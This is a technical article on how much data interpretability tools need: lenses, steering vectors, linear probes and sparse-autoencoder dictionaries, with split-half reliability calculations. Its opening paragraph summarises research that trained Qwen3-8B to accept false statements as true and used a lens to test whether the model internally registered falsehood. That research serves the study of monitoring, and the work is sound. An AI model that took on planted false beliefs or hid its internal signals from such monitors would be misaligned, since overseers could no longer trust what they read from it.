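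Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to treat false statements in a marked part of its prompt as true. Using a lens fitted to 24 texts, they then counted how many of the lens's top ten tokens were words like "false" or "wrong". In the original model, the average count just after the statement was 0.534 for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. In the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. A noisy lens could produce low counts by missing such words, but the same lens found them in the original model. To rule out sampling error, they would need to show that the contrast survives with a lens fitted to 24 other texts. They got similar results after refitting the lens on each trained model, but that tests whether training had made the original lens unsuitable, not whether 24 texts were enough.

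Small samples also tend to miss rare kinds of text, and comparing halves can't reveal that they are missing. A kind of text that makes up 2% of a corpus is absent from 62% of random samples of 24 prompts and from 13% of samples of 100.

Braun and colleagues used the lens, fitted on 100 prompts, to turn words of doubt and certainty into directions in Magistral 1.1. (A different Braun wrote the steering-vector study.) For each of four kinds of uncertainty, they subtracted the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction, then used the results to score the model's confidence in its answers. Averaging over words removes only part of the lens's noise, because every word direction comes from the same matrix. The subtraction removes what the two groups share, which may be signal or noise. The final directions could therefore agree better or worse across halves of the prompts than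 the matrices do. Testing this would require repeating the whole construction on each set of 50 prompts and comparing the directions and confidence scores.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of functional comparison between lenses fitted to 100 web texts per language. On the model Ministral-3-8B, refitting the lens on different texts in the same language changed its top token on 1% to 10% of test prompts. Switching between English and Chinese texts changed it on 64% to 100%. At 100 texts, the choice of corpus therefore mattered far more than the choice of texts within it, and comparing random halves of an English corpus would not have revealed this dependence on language. The top token is a strict measure, since a word and its translation count as different. At one layer, the same feature contributed most to the top tokens of both lenses on up to 78% of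 prompts.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* fitted a lens to the base version of Olmo-3-7B on 616 sequences, then applied it to three later versions without refitting it. Splitting those sequences in half would test the lens only for the base version. Justifying its reuse would require fitting a second lens to a later version and checking that it differs from the base version's lens no more than two lenses fitted to the base version differ from each other.

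*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used the same 1,000 prompts for three models that run some of their layers repeatedly. Sharing prompts makes comparisons between the models more precise, because an odd prompt affects all three. But the number 1,000 comes from a recipe for a different kind of model, and repeated layers lengthen the path from an early activation to the output. Split-half agreement at the activations furthest from the output is the test most worth running on these models.

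### Trained lenses

An optimiser fits the tuned lens's matrices and offsets. As with probes, this makes the Spearman–Brown formula only approximate, and unfinished training can be mistaken for sampling error.

With unlimited data, a Jacobian lens gives the average sensitivity of the output, whereas a tuned lens gives the best available prediction of it. In the example with Mars, the tuned lens for Sonnet 4.5 showed *red* from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed *color* and *Mars* before *red*. Close agreement between two halves of the data would not show that either lens reads out the right content, which is a question of validity. Trained lenses still depend on the corpus. He et al. also fitted lenses by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and on Qwen3.5-9B the lenses fitted to English and Chinese text disagreed about the top token on up to 94% of prompts.

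Cosine similarity can be especially misleading for a tuned lens in the early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's token vectors had a cosine of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, which has no fitted matrix. Nearly all the difference between the two lenses' predictions came from the tuned lens's offset. The trained matrix had stayed close to the identity, so matrices fitted on two halves of the data would agree closely even if they had captured almost nothing from the data. Subtracting the identity from both matrices before comparing them, and comparing the offsets separately, avoids this problem. Subtracting the identity also helps show what a Jacobian lens adds to the logit lens in the last layers.

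## Steering vectors

A steering vector takes much less compute to fit than a Jacobian lens, because it has d entries instead of d² and each contrasting pair needs only two forward passes. Collecting enough pairs is therefore usually easy. It is harder to decide what variation the pairs should cover and how to interpret the cosine between two steering vectors.

### Paired and unpaired averages

The square-root law applies directly to the usual recipe, which averages one difference vector per pair. Averaging the two sides separately and subtracting one mean from the other gives exactly the same vector. The pairing still reduces the error, because both activations in a pair come from the same question, and whatever that question adds to both cancels in the difference. If the two sides come from unrelated texts, nothing cancels, and the mean squared error is

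s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋

where each term is the variance of one side divided by its number of examples. The smaller group then limits the precision. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* subtracts the average activation of answers that ignore a hint in the prompt from that of answers that mention it. In one setting, the model Qwen-3.5 9B mentioned the hint in 41 answers and ignored it in 242. If both groups vary equally, the resulting vector is about as precise as one from 70 answers of each kind. Another 1,000 answers that ignore the hint would raise that number only to 79. A split-half test on such data should halve each group separately, so that neither half runs short of the rarer kind.

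The difference of means is also a good choice for stability. Wenkmann and Garreau compared ways of computing concept directions for a model of tabular data, and the difference of means gave the least variable direction for any given amount of computing time.

### Thirty-six behaviours

Braun tested how many pairs of activations a steering vector needs, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality, opinions and potentially dangerous behaviour. For each set, Braun recorded 500 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and averaged the differences within the pairs to get a reference vector. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, with 25 draws for each size, and computed the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference. Most behaviours passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough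 for most behaviours, and used 250 in later experiments.

Because the subsets lie inside the reference, these cosines overstate convergence. Braun does not correct for this, but the formula for nested comparisons makes it possible. For a behaviour at exactly 0.95 with 150 pairs,

0.95² = (1 + q/500) / (1 + q/150), so q ≈ 24.3.

Two independent vectors, each computed from 150 pairs, would then have a cosine similarity of only 1/(1 + 24.3/150), or about 0.86. This corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for a cosine of 0.95. The table extends the calculation to other sample sizes. Its values come from the formulas, not from Braun's measurements.

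| Pairs | Cosine with the 500-pair reference | Cosine between two independent vectors | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Behaviours above 0.95 have a smaller q and do better than this. Splitting the same 500 pairs into two halves of 250 would also provide a direct test. If q is 24.3, the halves should agree at about 0.91.

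Braun remarks elsewhere that vectors resampled from 200 to 500 examples have cosines above 0.99. If the samples were independent, q would have to be below about 2 for 200 examples or 5 for 500. But each set has only 1,000 questions, so two random samples of 500 would share 250 on average, and this overlap probably explains part of the agreement.

### Why some vectors converge sooner

Braun measured how steerable each behaviour was by adding its vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recording how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose as the strength increased. In a second convergence experiment, which used 10 to 100 pairs, the vectors for more steerable behaviours generally approached the reference with fewer pairs.

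The speed of convergence depends on how well the individual differences agree with one another. Let ρ be the average cosine between the difference vectors of two pairs. If the differences have similar lengths,

ρ ≈ ‖t‖² / (‖t‖² + s²) = 1 / (1 + q).

A single pair is like a test with one item, and ρ is its reliability. The general Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of n pairs:

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 1 / (1 + q/n)

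This is the full-sample reliability R. Faster convergence therefore follows mathematically from better agreement among the differences, but the link to steering is empirical. Among the 36 behaviours, those whose individual differences agreed more closely with their average tended to have larger steering effects and fewer examples that steer the wrong way.

The lengths of the vectors provide a check on q. In the most steerable sets, the individual difference vectors were on average about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable sets, they were more than four times as long. Lengths varied little within a set, so the square of this length ratio is roughly 1 + q, which makes q about 3 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 15 for the least. A behaviour with a q of 24.3 should have a ratio of about 5, which fits the least steerable group. Reaching a cosine of 0.98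 with the target would take about 73 pairs at q = 3 and 364 at q = 15.

More pairs would help a slow vector converge, but they would not make it steer well. At a q of 24.3, Braun's 250-pair vectors already have a cosine of about 0.95 with their target, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason steering fails. The differences from individual pairs have an average cosine of only about 0.2 with that target, and averaging more pairs does not change this.

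Fast convergence doesn't guarantee good steering either. Braun also built vectors from six other types of prompt, some beginning with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. When the prompt contained an instruction but no answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviours, but the vectors steered no better on average. This is likely because the instruction adds a similar shift to every pair. Averaging doesn't remove the shift, so it becomes part of the vector that the estimates converge to, whether or not it helps change the model's answers.

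Sample size also affects the length of a steering vector. *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025) reports that vectors built from more examples steered better and could be applied at greater strengths before text quality collapsed, even though the raw difference between the positive and negative activations shrank. These results make sense if small samples leave noise in the vector, because noise adds length. At a q of 24, a vector from 10 pairs is typically 1.8 times as long as its target, and one from 250 pairs only 1.05 times. With the same multiplier, the 10-pair vector changes the activations more, but noise accounts for about 70% of its squared length. A fair comparison of sample sizes should therefore use vectors of equal length.

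### Comparing two concepts

Researchers often use the cosine between two steering vectors to judge whether a model represents two concepts similarly. Noise usually lowers this cosine, so a value of 0.60 could come from precise vectors for two different concepts or from noisy vectors for nearly identical ones. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how closely each vector matches one fitted to new data for the same concept.

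Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured the split-half reliability of emotion directions in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli inserted recordings of ten speakers, with 800 clips per emotion, into Moshi's output so that the model processed them as its own speech. Each emotion's direction was the average activation near the end of its clips minus the same average for neutral clips. Kuli then built each direction from five speakers and compared it with directions built from the other five.

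At layer 24, the angry directions from the two groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with each other and 0.60 with surprise. For the happy directions, these cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. By contrast, the sad directions' cosine with each other was 0.58 higher than with any other emotion.

Taken alone, a cosine of 0.60 suggests that anger and surprise are quite different, at 53 degrees apart. But the angry direction moves by 49 degrees when only the speakers change. Spearman's correction for attenuation takes this into account. All the directions come from five speakers, so the half-sample agreements are the right reliabilities to use, without the Spearman–Brown step. For surprise, the agreement with itself must lie between 0.61 and 0.65, because Kuli reports that each of the three similar emotions led its nearest rival by 0.01 to 0.05. Kuli does not apply the correction, but these figures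 give

anger and surprise: 0.60 / √(0.65 × 0.61) = 0.95, or 0.92 if surprise is at 0.65

happiness and surprise: 0.59 / √(0.60 × 0.61) = 0.98, or 0.94 if surprise is at 0.65

The targets for these emotions are therefore probably only about 13 to 23 degrees apart. These estimates are rough because ten speakers can be split in half in 126 ways, and a lead of 0.01 could easily reverse in another split.

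Recording more people would make each direction more precise but would barely separate these emotions. By the usual formulas, an angry direction computed from all ten speakers has a cosine of about 0.89 with its target, and reaching 0.98 would take about 65 speakers. More clips of the same ten speakers would help little if most of the noise comes from differences between speakers.

The steering results are consistent with the geometry. When Kuli steered Moshi towards anger, an automatic classifier gave the speech an average score of 0.18 for anger and 0.33 for happiness. Steering towards surprise gave 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happiness. Steering towards sadness gave 0.65 for sadness, more than the 0.45 that real sad recordings received. Yet a linear probe could tell anger, happiness and surprise apart in 68% of clips from speakers it had not been trained on, compared with 33% by chance.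 The activations differ between these emotions, but subtracting averages does not isolate the difference. Moshi's limits also contribute, because it kept only 40% of the anger score when it re-rendered real angry recordings.

Using separate speakers for the two emotions, rather than all ten speakers for both, cut the cosines between emotions by about a third. Kuli attributes the difference to speaker identity. The neutral clips may also contribute, because every direction subtracts the same neutral average and so contains the same noise from it. If there were no signal and every average were equally noisy, two such directions would have an expected cosine of about 0.5. A comparison between concepts therefore needs separate neutral examples as well as separate examples of each concept.

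Liu and colleagues used a similar benchmark in their study of diabetes risk. They computed one direction for raising the stated cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and another for raising the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed case by the same amounts. If a model represents which mistake is worse, the two directions should be opposite. In Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine instead stayed close to the split-half agreement of a single direction for the first 30 layers, then fell to around 0.8. This suggests that the activations mostly reflected the size of the number rather than which mistake it described.

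This comparison makes the directions look more alike than they are, for two reasons. The split-half figure comes from half as many patients as the directions being compared, so the ceiling it sets is a little too low. Both directions also come from the same patients, so they may share some noise. A cosine near the ceiling is therefore weaker evidence of a common direction than it seems, but the fall to 0.8 probably reflects a real difference.

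Comparing the cosine between two steering vectors with chance tests whether they are related, not how reliable each one is. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, vectors built from a model's own answers and from templated answers had a cosine of 0.80 on Gemma-3 12B and −0.01 on Qwen-3.5 9B. The chance spread is about 0.02, so the Gemma vectors are clearly related. The Qwen vectors could have unrelated targets, or one of them could be mostly noise, and we would need to know the reliability of each vector to tell which.

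The study does apply the correction to steering effects. When a vector built for one type of hint was used on a second type, its effect had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect of the vector built for that second type. Both effects were measured on the same questions and against the same unsteered answers, which could have inflated the correlation. Measuring them on separate halves of the questions lowered it to 0.41, but at that sample size each effect correlated about as weakly with itself across halves. After correction for this unreliability, the correlation between the two effects was consistent with 1, although the estimate was imprecise.

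### Splitting by speaker, template or topic

Kuli's split by speaker tests whether five new speakers would give the same direction. A random split of the clips would put every speaker in both halves, so it would test only whether there were enough clips from those ten speakers.

When pairs are built from templates, the choice of split can change whether a steering vector appears to have converged. Suppose the target vector has length 1, the noise variance is 1 between templates and 24 between pairs within a template, and there are ten templates with 20 pairs each. If every template contributes equally to both halves, the expected agreement is 0.82, rising to 0.98 with 200 pairs per template. If each half gets five whole templates, the expected agreement is 0.69 with 20 pairs per template and 0.82 with 200. The extra pairs mainly make the estimate more precise for these ten wordings.

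In Braun's results, vectors built for the same behaviour from different types of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Each vector used 250 pairs, so sampling error can explain little of this disagreement, and the prompt types must have different target directions. This is partly because some prompts already include the answer and others stop just before it, so the activations come from different points in the model's processing.

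Biologists draw a similar distinction when they measure how editing a gene changes the activity of other genes in a cell. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) compares the average change in random halves of the edited cells, but only to check sampling precision. To test reproducibility, the researchers compared different guides, the molecules that direct the edit to a chosen gene. Once they accounted for the size of the change, the coherence of the cells' responses did not predict how well two guides for the same gene agreed. In the larger dataset, the correlation across 104 genes was 0.006. The guides correspond to templates and the cells to pairs.

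Splitting by topic tests whether a direction holds across topics. For an honesty vector, one half of the pairs might come from questions about medicine and the other from questions about money. Low agreement could mean that each half is too small or that honesty has a different direction in each topic. Measuring split-half agreement within each topic and applying the correction for attenuation can separate these explanations. If the cosine is 0.80 within each topic and 0.76 between them, all with equally large samples, the corrected cosine is 0.95 and one vector may serve both topics. If the cosine between topics is only 0.40, the corrected cosine is 0.50, and more pairs on the same two topics would not make the directions match.

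## Linear probes

The same labelled activations can yield both a difference-of-means steering vector and a linear probe, and the probe's direction is often less stable. Unlike an average, which weights every example equally, a classifier gives more weight to the examples it predicts badly, and it may rely on dimensions in which the activations hardly vary.

### The logistic loss and its single optimum

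Most probes use logistic regression. With labels yᵢ of 1 or 0 and predicted probabilities ŷᵢ, fitting minimises

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first part, the *logistic loss*, is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part, the *regulariser*, penalises large weights, with a strength λ that the researcher sets. The logistic loss has no poor local minima where an optimiser could get stuck, and the penalty makes the total curve upwards in every direction of w, so exactly one w minimises the total.

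So a penalised probe trained to convergence is the same for every seed, and differences between seeds are a sign that training has not converged. This explains why the preference directions of Eldagla and colleagues differed between seeds only until training had run long enough. Convergence can also be checked from a single run, because once b has its best value for the current w, the distance from w to the optimum is at most the length of the gradient divided by λ.

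At the optimum the gradient is zero, which gives

w = (1/(λn)) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) hᵢ

The probe is thus a weighted sum of the training activations. An example has a weight of 0.01 if the probe assigns a probability of 0.99 to its correct label, and a weight of 0.50 if the probe assigns 0.50. Adding data changes the probe's predictions and hence the weights of the old examples, so the Spearman–Brown formula is only approximate for probes.

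The penalty λ determines how far the probe's direction w departs from the difference of class means. If λ is very large, every prediction stays near 0.5, and w points along that difference when the classes have equally many examples. If λ is tiny and a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, only the examples closest to the boundary determine w.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

A linear probe can normally separate its training classes perfectly when there are fewer examples than dimensions. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that some set of weights then almost always gives every training example exactly the desired score, such as 1 for one class and −1 for the other. This is true even if the labels are random.

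Without a penalty, separable data have no best w, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss. The weights grow without limit, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a convergence rate of 1/log(t) after t steps of fixed size, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the remaining distance from that direction. The training loss is close to zero long before the direction converges. Two unpenalised probes can therefore differ because one trained for longer.

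A penalty restores a single optimum, but it also strongly influences which direction is chosen. Since w is a sum of training activations, it lies in the space they span. For a probe fitted to 64 sentences in 2,048 dimensions, that space has at most 64 dimensions. Probes fitted to separate halves lie in two different spaces of at most 32 dimensions each, so they can agree only as far as those spaces overlap.

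Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, provide a direct measurement. They fitted ten penalised logistic probes for toxic responses in the small model Gemma-3-1B, each to a different set of 500 examples. The ten directions had a mean cosine of only 0.25, with a range of about 0.17 to 0.33. Such probes still detected toxicity well. Even after Wehner and Fritz had fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, probes that played no part in the fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.957. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

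Wehner and Fritz attribute the disagreement to variation between samples, the many nearly equivalent directions in a high-dimensional space, and training that ends in different local minima. The first two explanations are sufficient. The third does not apply because each of these losses has only one minimum, which moves when the examples change.

Averaging the ten directions would give a more reliable one. The Spearman–Brown formula applies because the result is an average, and it gives a reliability of 10 × 0.25/(1 + 9 × 0.25), or 0.77. But as more probes are added, this average converges to the typical direction of a 500-example probe, which may differ from the direction of one probe fitted to unlimited data.

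### Different weights, same scores

Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.99. The probe (1, 0) outputs the first coordinate, and the probe (0, 1) outputs the second. Their cosine similarity is 0, but their outputs correlate at 0.99, so they rank texts almost identically.

Small samples easily produce such differences. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction for a probe is Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means. Suppose the true δ and the best direction are both (1, 1), and that within each class the sum of the two coordinates has 199 times the variance of their difference. With 25 examples per class, the measured δ might well be (1.02, 0.98). A difference-of-means probe uses this direction, which has a cosine of 0.9998 with the true δ. But multiplying by Σ⁻¹ magnifies an error in the difference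 between the coordinates 199 times more than an error in their sum, so the direction becomes (2.50, −1.50), even if Σ is known exactly. Its cosine with the best direction is 0.24, an angle of 76 degrees, but within each class its scores correlate at 0.96 with those of the best probe.

The *covariance-weighted cosine*, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, repairs the comparison:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

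The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the scores on whatever data Σ describes. For the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 0.99.

This formula compares weights, so it uses Σ itself. It is easy to confuse with the better-known Mahalanobis distance, which compares data points and uses the inverse of Σ. For the two probes in the example, the inverse would give −0.99, making them look almost opposite, and using only the variances, without the correlations, would give 0. In real activations, Ying and colleagues found that the full formula accounted for 94% of the variation in how well probes transferred to new datasets on general language benchmarks, while the variances-only version accounted for 0.2%.

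The choice of data for Σ also matters. It should come from texts like those the probe will score, preferably held-out ones. If those texts include both classes, two probes agree partly because both separate the classes. Take two probes whose class means lie four standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.998, and suppose that their scores are unrelated within each class. Their covariance-weighted cosine is still 0.80. Computing Σ within classes and averaging gives 0 instead, and shows that the probes share nothing beyond the label. (Ying and colleagues recommend the total covariance, but for a different purpose, predicting AUROC. That prediction worked less well when the reference direction was a difference of means.)

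Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, used the total covariance to check a detector of AI-generated images. Five refits of a linear detector agreed at 0.989. They also fitted a version that projects the image representation onto eight axes and takes a weighted sum of the results. The combined direction agreed at 0.963 across refits, but the individual axes agreed at only 0.289 after matching, so interpreting them one by one would have meant describing an accident of training.

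### When the raw weights still matter

Agreement between scores is enough if the probe only has to score texts. Three other uses depend on the weights themselves:

- *Steering.* Adding 3 × (1, 0) to an activation raises the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. In the example, the two coordinates normally differ by about 0.14, so the result is an activation unlike any the model produces. Adding 3 × (0, 1) creates a different abnormal activation, and the model may respond differently.
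- *Erasure.* Researchers sometimes remove a probe's direction from the activations to test whether the model needs it. Removing (1, 0) leaves the second coordinate intact, and with it nearly all the information.
- *Reading the weights.* A claim that a direction resembles some named concept, or depends mostly on certain coordinates, is a claim about w.

The experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* illustrate the first two. The researchers fitted a probe for truth to data from several domains, removed its direction from the activations, then fitted another and repeated. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, yet each classified statements well in every domain, so erasing one of them doesn't erase the information. In steering, directions specific to one domain increased the model's confidence in correct answers, whereas a direction that worked across domains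 slightly reduced performance. We therefore can't infer much about what adding a direction will do from how well it predicts a property.

For these uses, split-half agreement should use the plain cosine, and a low value is a real problem.

### What the theorem on concept activation vectors covers

Wenkmann and Garreau studied *concept activation vectors*, which are directions that separate n examples of a concept from N random ones. Their 1/N result for penalised logistic regression rests on a theorem about β_N, the direction fitted with N random examples, and its limit β_∞. As N grows, √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. They give corresponding results for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, and for a curved version called concept activation regions.

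The experiments show variance falling as N grows, but they give weaker support for the exact 1/N rate. At each N from 10 to 300, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 vectors, measured their total variance, and repeated this ten times. They then fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the results. A pure 1/N law would reduce the variance by 97% over this range. For one layer of the image model ResNet-50, the fitted curves fall by 95% for the difference of means, 86% for logistic regression and only 37% for the hinge loss. The theorem assumes that N grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed, but most of the layers tested have more than 300 dimensions, which is the largest N tested. Random ordering in the optimiser may also add noise that doesn't depend on N.

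A more important limit is that the n concept examples stay fixed, and the proof's limiting equations show what this leaves out. If the random activations are normally distributed with mean μ₀ and covariance S, then

β_∞ = (S + (λ/n)I)⁻¹ (x̄ − μ₀)

where x̄ is the average of the concept examples, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the penalty on the summed loss. Any error in x̄ goes straight into β_∞, so more random examples cannot remove it. The inverse also magnifies errors along dimensions with little variance, as in the example with two coordinates. A larger λ limits this magnification, which fits the finding that stronger penalties made the vectors less variable.

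The omitted error, which comes from sampling the concept examples, can easily be the larger one. For a difference of means with 50 concept examples and 300 random ones, all equally variable, the concept examples contribute 86% of the variance. Using ten times as many random examples would reduce the total by only 13%. Wenkmann and Garreau did vary the number of concept examples in a supplementary experiment, though they gave no theorem for this case. Larger sets generally gave more stable vectors for every kind of data tested. A split-half test should therefore divide the concept examples as well as the random ones.

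### How many examples before performance levels off

Researchers who train probes to monitor a model usually ask when the probe stops improving at its task. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models generated the training conversations, from either a general or a detailed prompt. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws per size, and tested them on 14 sets of other conversations. The main experiments used Gemma-3-27B, with checks on three smaller models.

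Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L the starting level, U the final level and k the steepness. The *half-gain size*, m, is the number of examples that yields half the total improvement. Its median was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. Most purposes require more than half the gain. Reaching 90% of it takes 9^(1/k) × m examples. For m = 22, that is 66 examples if k is 2 and 198 if k is 1.

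The next table divides the variance of log m across 383 curves among its possible sources.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Test set (mostly which concept it belongs to) | 42–45% |
| Model that wrote the training data | 3–5% |
| Model being probed | 1–2% |
| General or detailed prompt | under 1% |
| Unexplained | 51% |

Random sampling of the training data accounts for 22 percentage points of the unexplained half. For the instruction-following curves alone, the choice of model that generated the data mattered as much as the choice of test set.

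Individual estimates of the half-gain size m are very uncertain. Each curve has four parameters fitted to only six or seven training-set sizes. If the curve is still rising at 590 examples, a high final level with a large m fits about as well as a lower level with a smaller m. On a third of the curves that showed any real gain, the 95% interval for m spanned more than a factor of ten. Another 68 curves were flat and had no half-gain size. Most of these came from instruction-following data that never raised the probe above chance, so the median of 164 leaves out the worst cases. The difference between concepts is more certain than any single estimate, since it also appeared with real training conversations.

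Probes for instruction-following need more data because training on one kind of example helps little with the others. When the training data matched the kind of conversation in the test set, the median half-gain size was between 7 and 11 generated examples for every concept. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation also worked on the other kinds, but a probe trained to spot unjustified refusals, for example, was little help in detecting replies that contradict a source. Using a mixed training set instead of only matching conversations made the half-gain size about five times as large for instruction-following and 1.2 times as large for high-stakes situations.

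### Learning curves and split halves can disagree

A learning curve measures a probe's performance, which can level off while the fit is still changing a great deal. A split-half test can detect that change. Consider a difference-of-means probe whose noise is equally strong in every direction, with class means six standard deviations apart along the best direction. By a formula that Ying and colleagues use, its AUROC is Φ(6c/√2), where c is the probe's cosine with its target and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Checkervarty treats a curve as saturated when no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01. This probe reaches that point at an AUROC of 0.988, where two independent fits have a cosine of only 0.28. Raising that cosine to 0.90 would take 23 times as much data and add just 0.012 to the AUROC. The extra data would be wasted on a monitor, but stopping at the plateau would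 be a mistake for someone who wants to steer with the direction or interpret it.

Split halves can mislead in the other direction by suggesting that a probe needs more data when it doesn't. In Checkervarty's high-stakes data, the difference-of-means directions for the four kinds of conversation were nearly perpendicular, yet a direction from one kind classified the others with an AUROC of 0.95. If each half of the data contained different kinds, a low cosine between the halves' directions would wrongly suggest that the probe couldn't work across kinds. Comparing scores instead of weights would probably avoid this error.

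Probes trained on separate halves of the data can also agree closely and still perform poorly. With instruction-following data that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from the general prompt, the mean AUROC rose to 0.778 at 80 examples and then fell to 0.712 at 590. Checkervarty did not compare halves, but halves normally agree more as the sample grows, so a split-half test would probably have shown steady improvement. The extra data brought the probe closer to the one that unlimited data of the same kind would produce, but that probe suited the test conversations less well. Only a test on those conversations could reveal the mismatch, and the same is true of probes that track a confound.

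## Sparse dictionaries and the amount of data

The performance of a probe or sparse autoencoder can level off while its learned directions are still changing. Measuring the change in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary takes an extra step because its features have no fixed order.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Swapping features 12 and 500, along with their encoder directions, offsets and decoder directions, doesn't change the autoencoder's output for any activation, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The random initialization normally determines the order of the features. Two dictionaries with identical features in unrelated orders would therefore have an average cosine near zero if we compared them entry by entry.

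Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, solve this by *feature matching*. They pair the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, matching encoder and decoder directions separately. The encoder direction determines when a feature is active and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction, so two features can agree on one and differ on the other. A feature counts as *shared* only if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7.

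The table compares a dictionary with features a₁, a₂ and a₃ to another with b₁, b₂ and b₃. Each cell gives the decoder cosine, then the encoder cosine.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| a₂ | 0.80 / 0.30 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| a₃ | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.10 |

The decoder cosines between entries with the same index average only 0.30. Picking the highest remaining cosine each time would pair a₁ with b₃ and a₂ with b₁. That leaves a₃ with b₂, whose cosine is 0.20, and the total is 1.95. The best pairing keeps a₁ with b₃ but matches a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₁, for a total of 2.42.

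Three features allow only six pairings, but nobody could check every pairing of 16,384 features. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best one without doing so. It converts each cosine into a cost, 1 minus the cosine. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column changes the cost of every pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the best. For the decoder cosines above:

1. The costs are (0.90, 0.95, 0.05) for a₁, (0.20, 0.25, 0.90) for a₂ and (0.28, 0.80, 0.95) for a₃.
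2. Subtracting each row's smallest cost gives (0.85, 0.90, 0), (0, 0.05, 0.70) and (0, 0.52, 0.67).
3. Subtracting each column's smallest cost gives (0.85, 0.85, 0), (0, 0, 0.70) and (0, 0.47, 0.67).
4. The only way to choose one zero from every row and every column is a₁ with b₃, a₂ with b₂, and a₃ with b₁. If there were no such choice, the algorithm would adjust the costs further until there was.

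The encoder cosines give the same pairing, so whether a feature is shared depends on the lower of its two cosines. The lower cosine is 0.90 for a₁, 0.60 for a₂ and 0.72 for a₃. All three features are shared at a threshold of 0.5, two at 0.7, one at 0.8 and none at 0.95. If a₃'s decoder cosine fell by 0.03, the shared fraction at 0.7 would drop from two thirds to one third.

The choice of threshold matters less if few cosines lie near it. In dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found two fairly distinct groups of features, those with a close counterpart in the other dictionary and those with nothing similar there. Matching each feature to its most similar counterpart, even if several features had the same one, gave almost the same share of matched features as one-to-one matching. With either method, chance alone produces cosines above zero, because each feature has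 thousands of candidates. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.09, far below 0.7.

### From 5 million to 500 million tokens

Ghosh and colleagues used this criterion to study how much data a dictionary needs. They trained dictionaries on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, with four designs that differ mainly in how they select the active features:

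- *ReLU* keeps every feature with a positive score.
- *JumpReLU* keeps features whose scores exceed a learned threshold.
- *BatchTopK* keeps the highest scores in a batch, so that an average of 80 or 160 features are active per token.
- *Matryoshka BatchTopK* does the same with nested groups of features.

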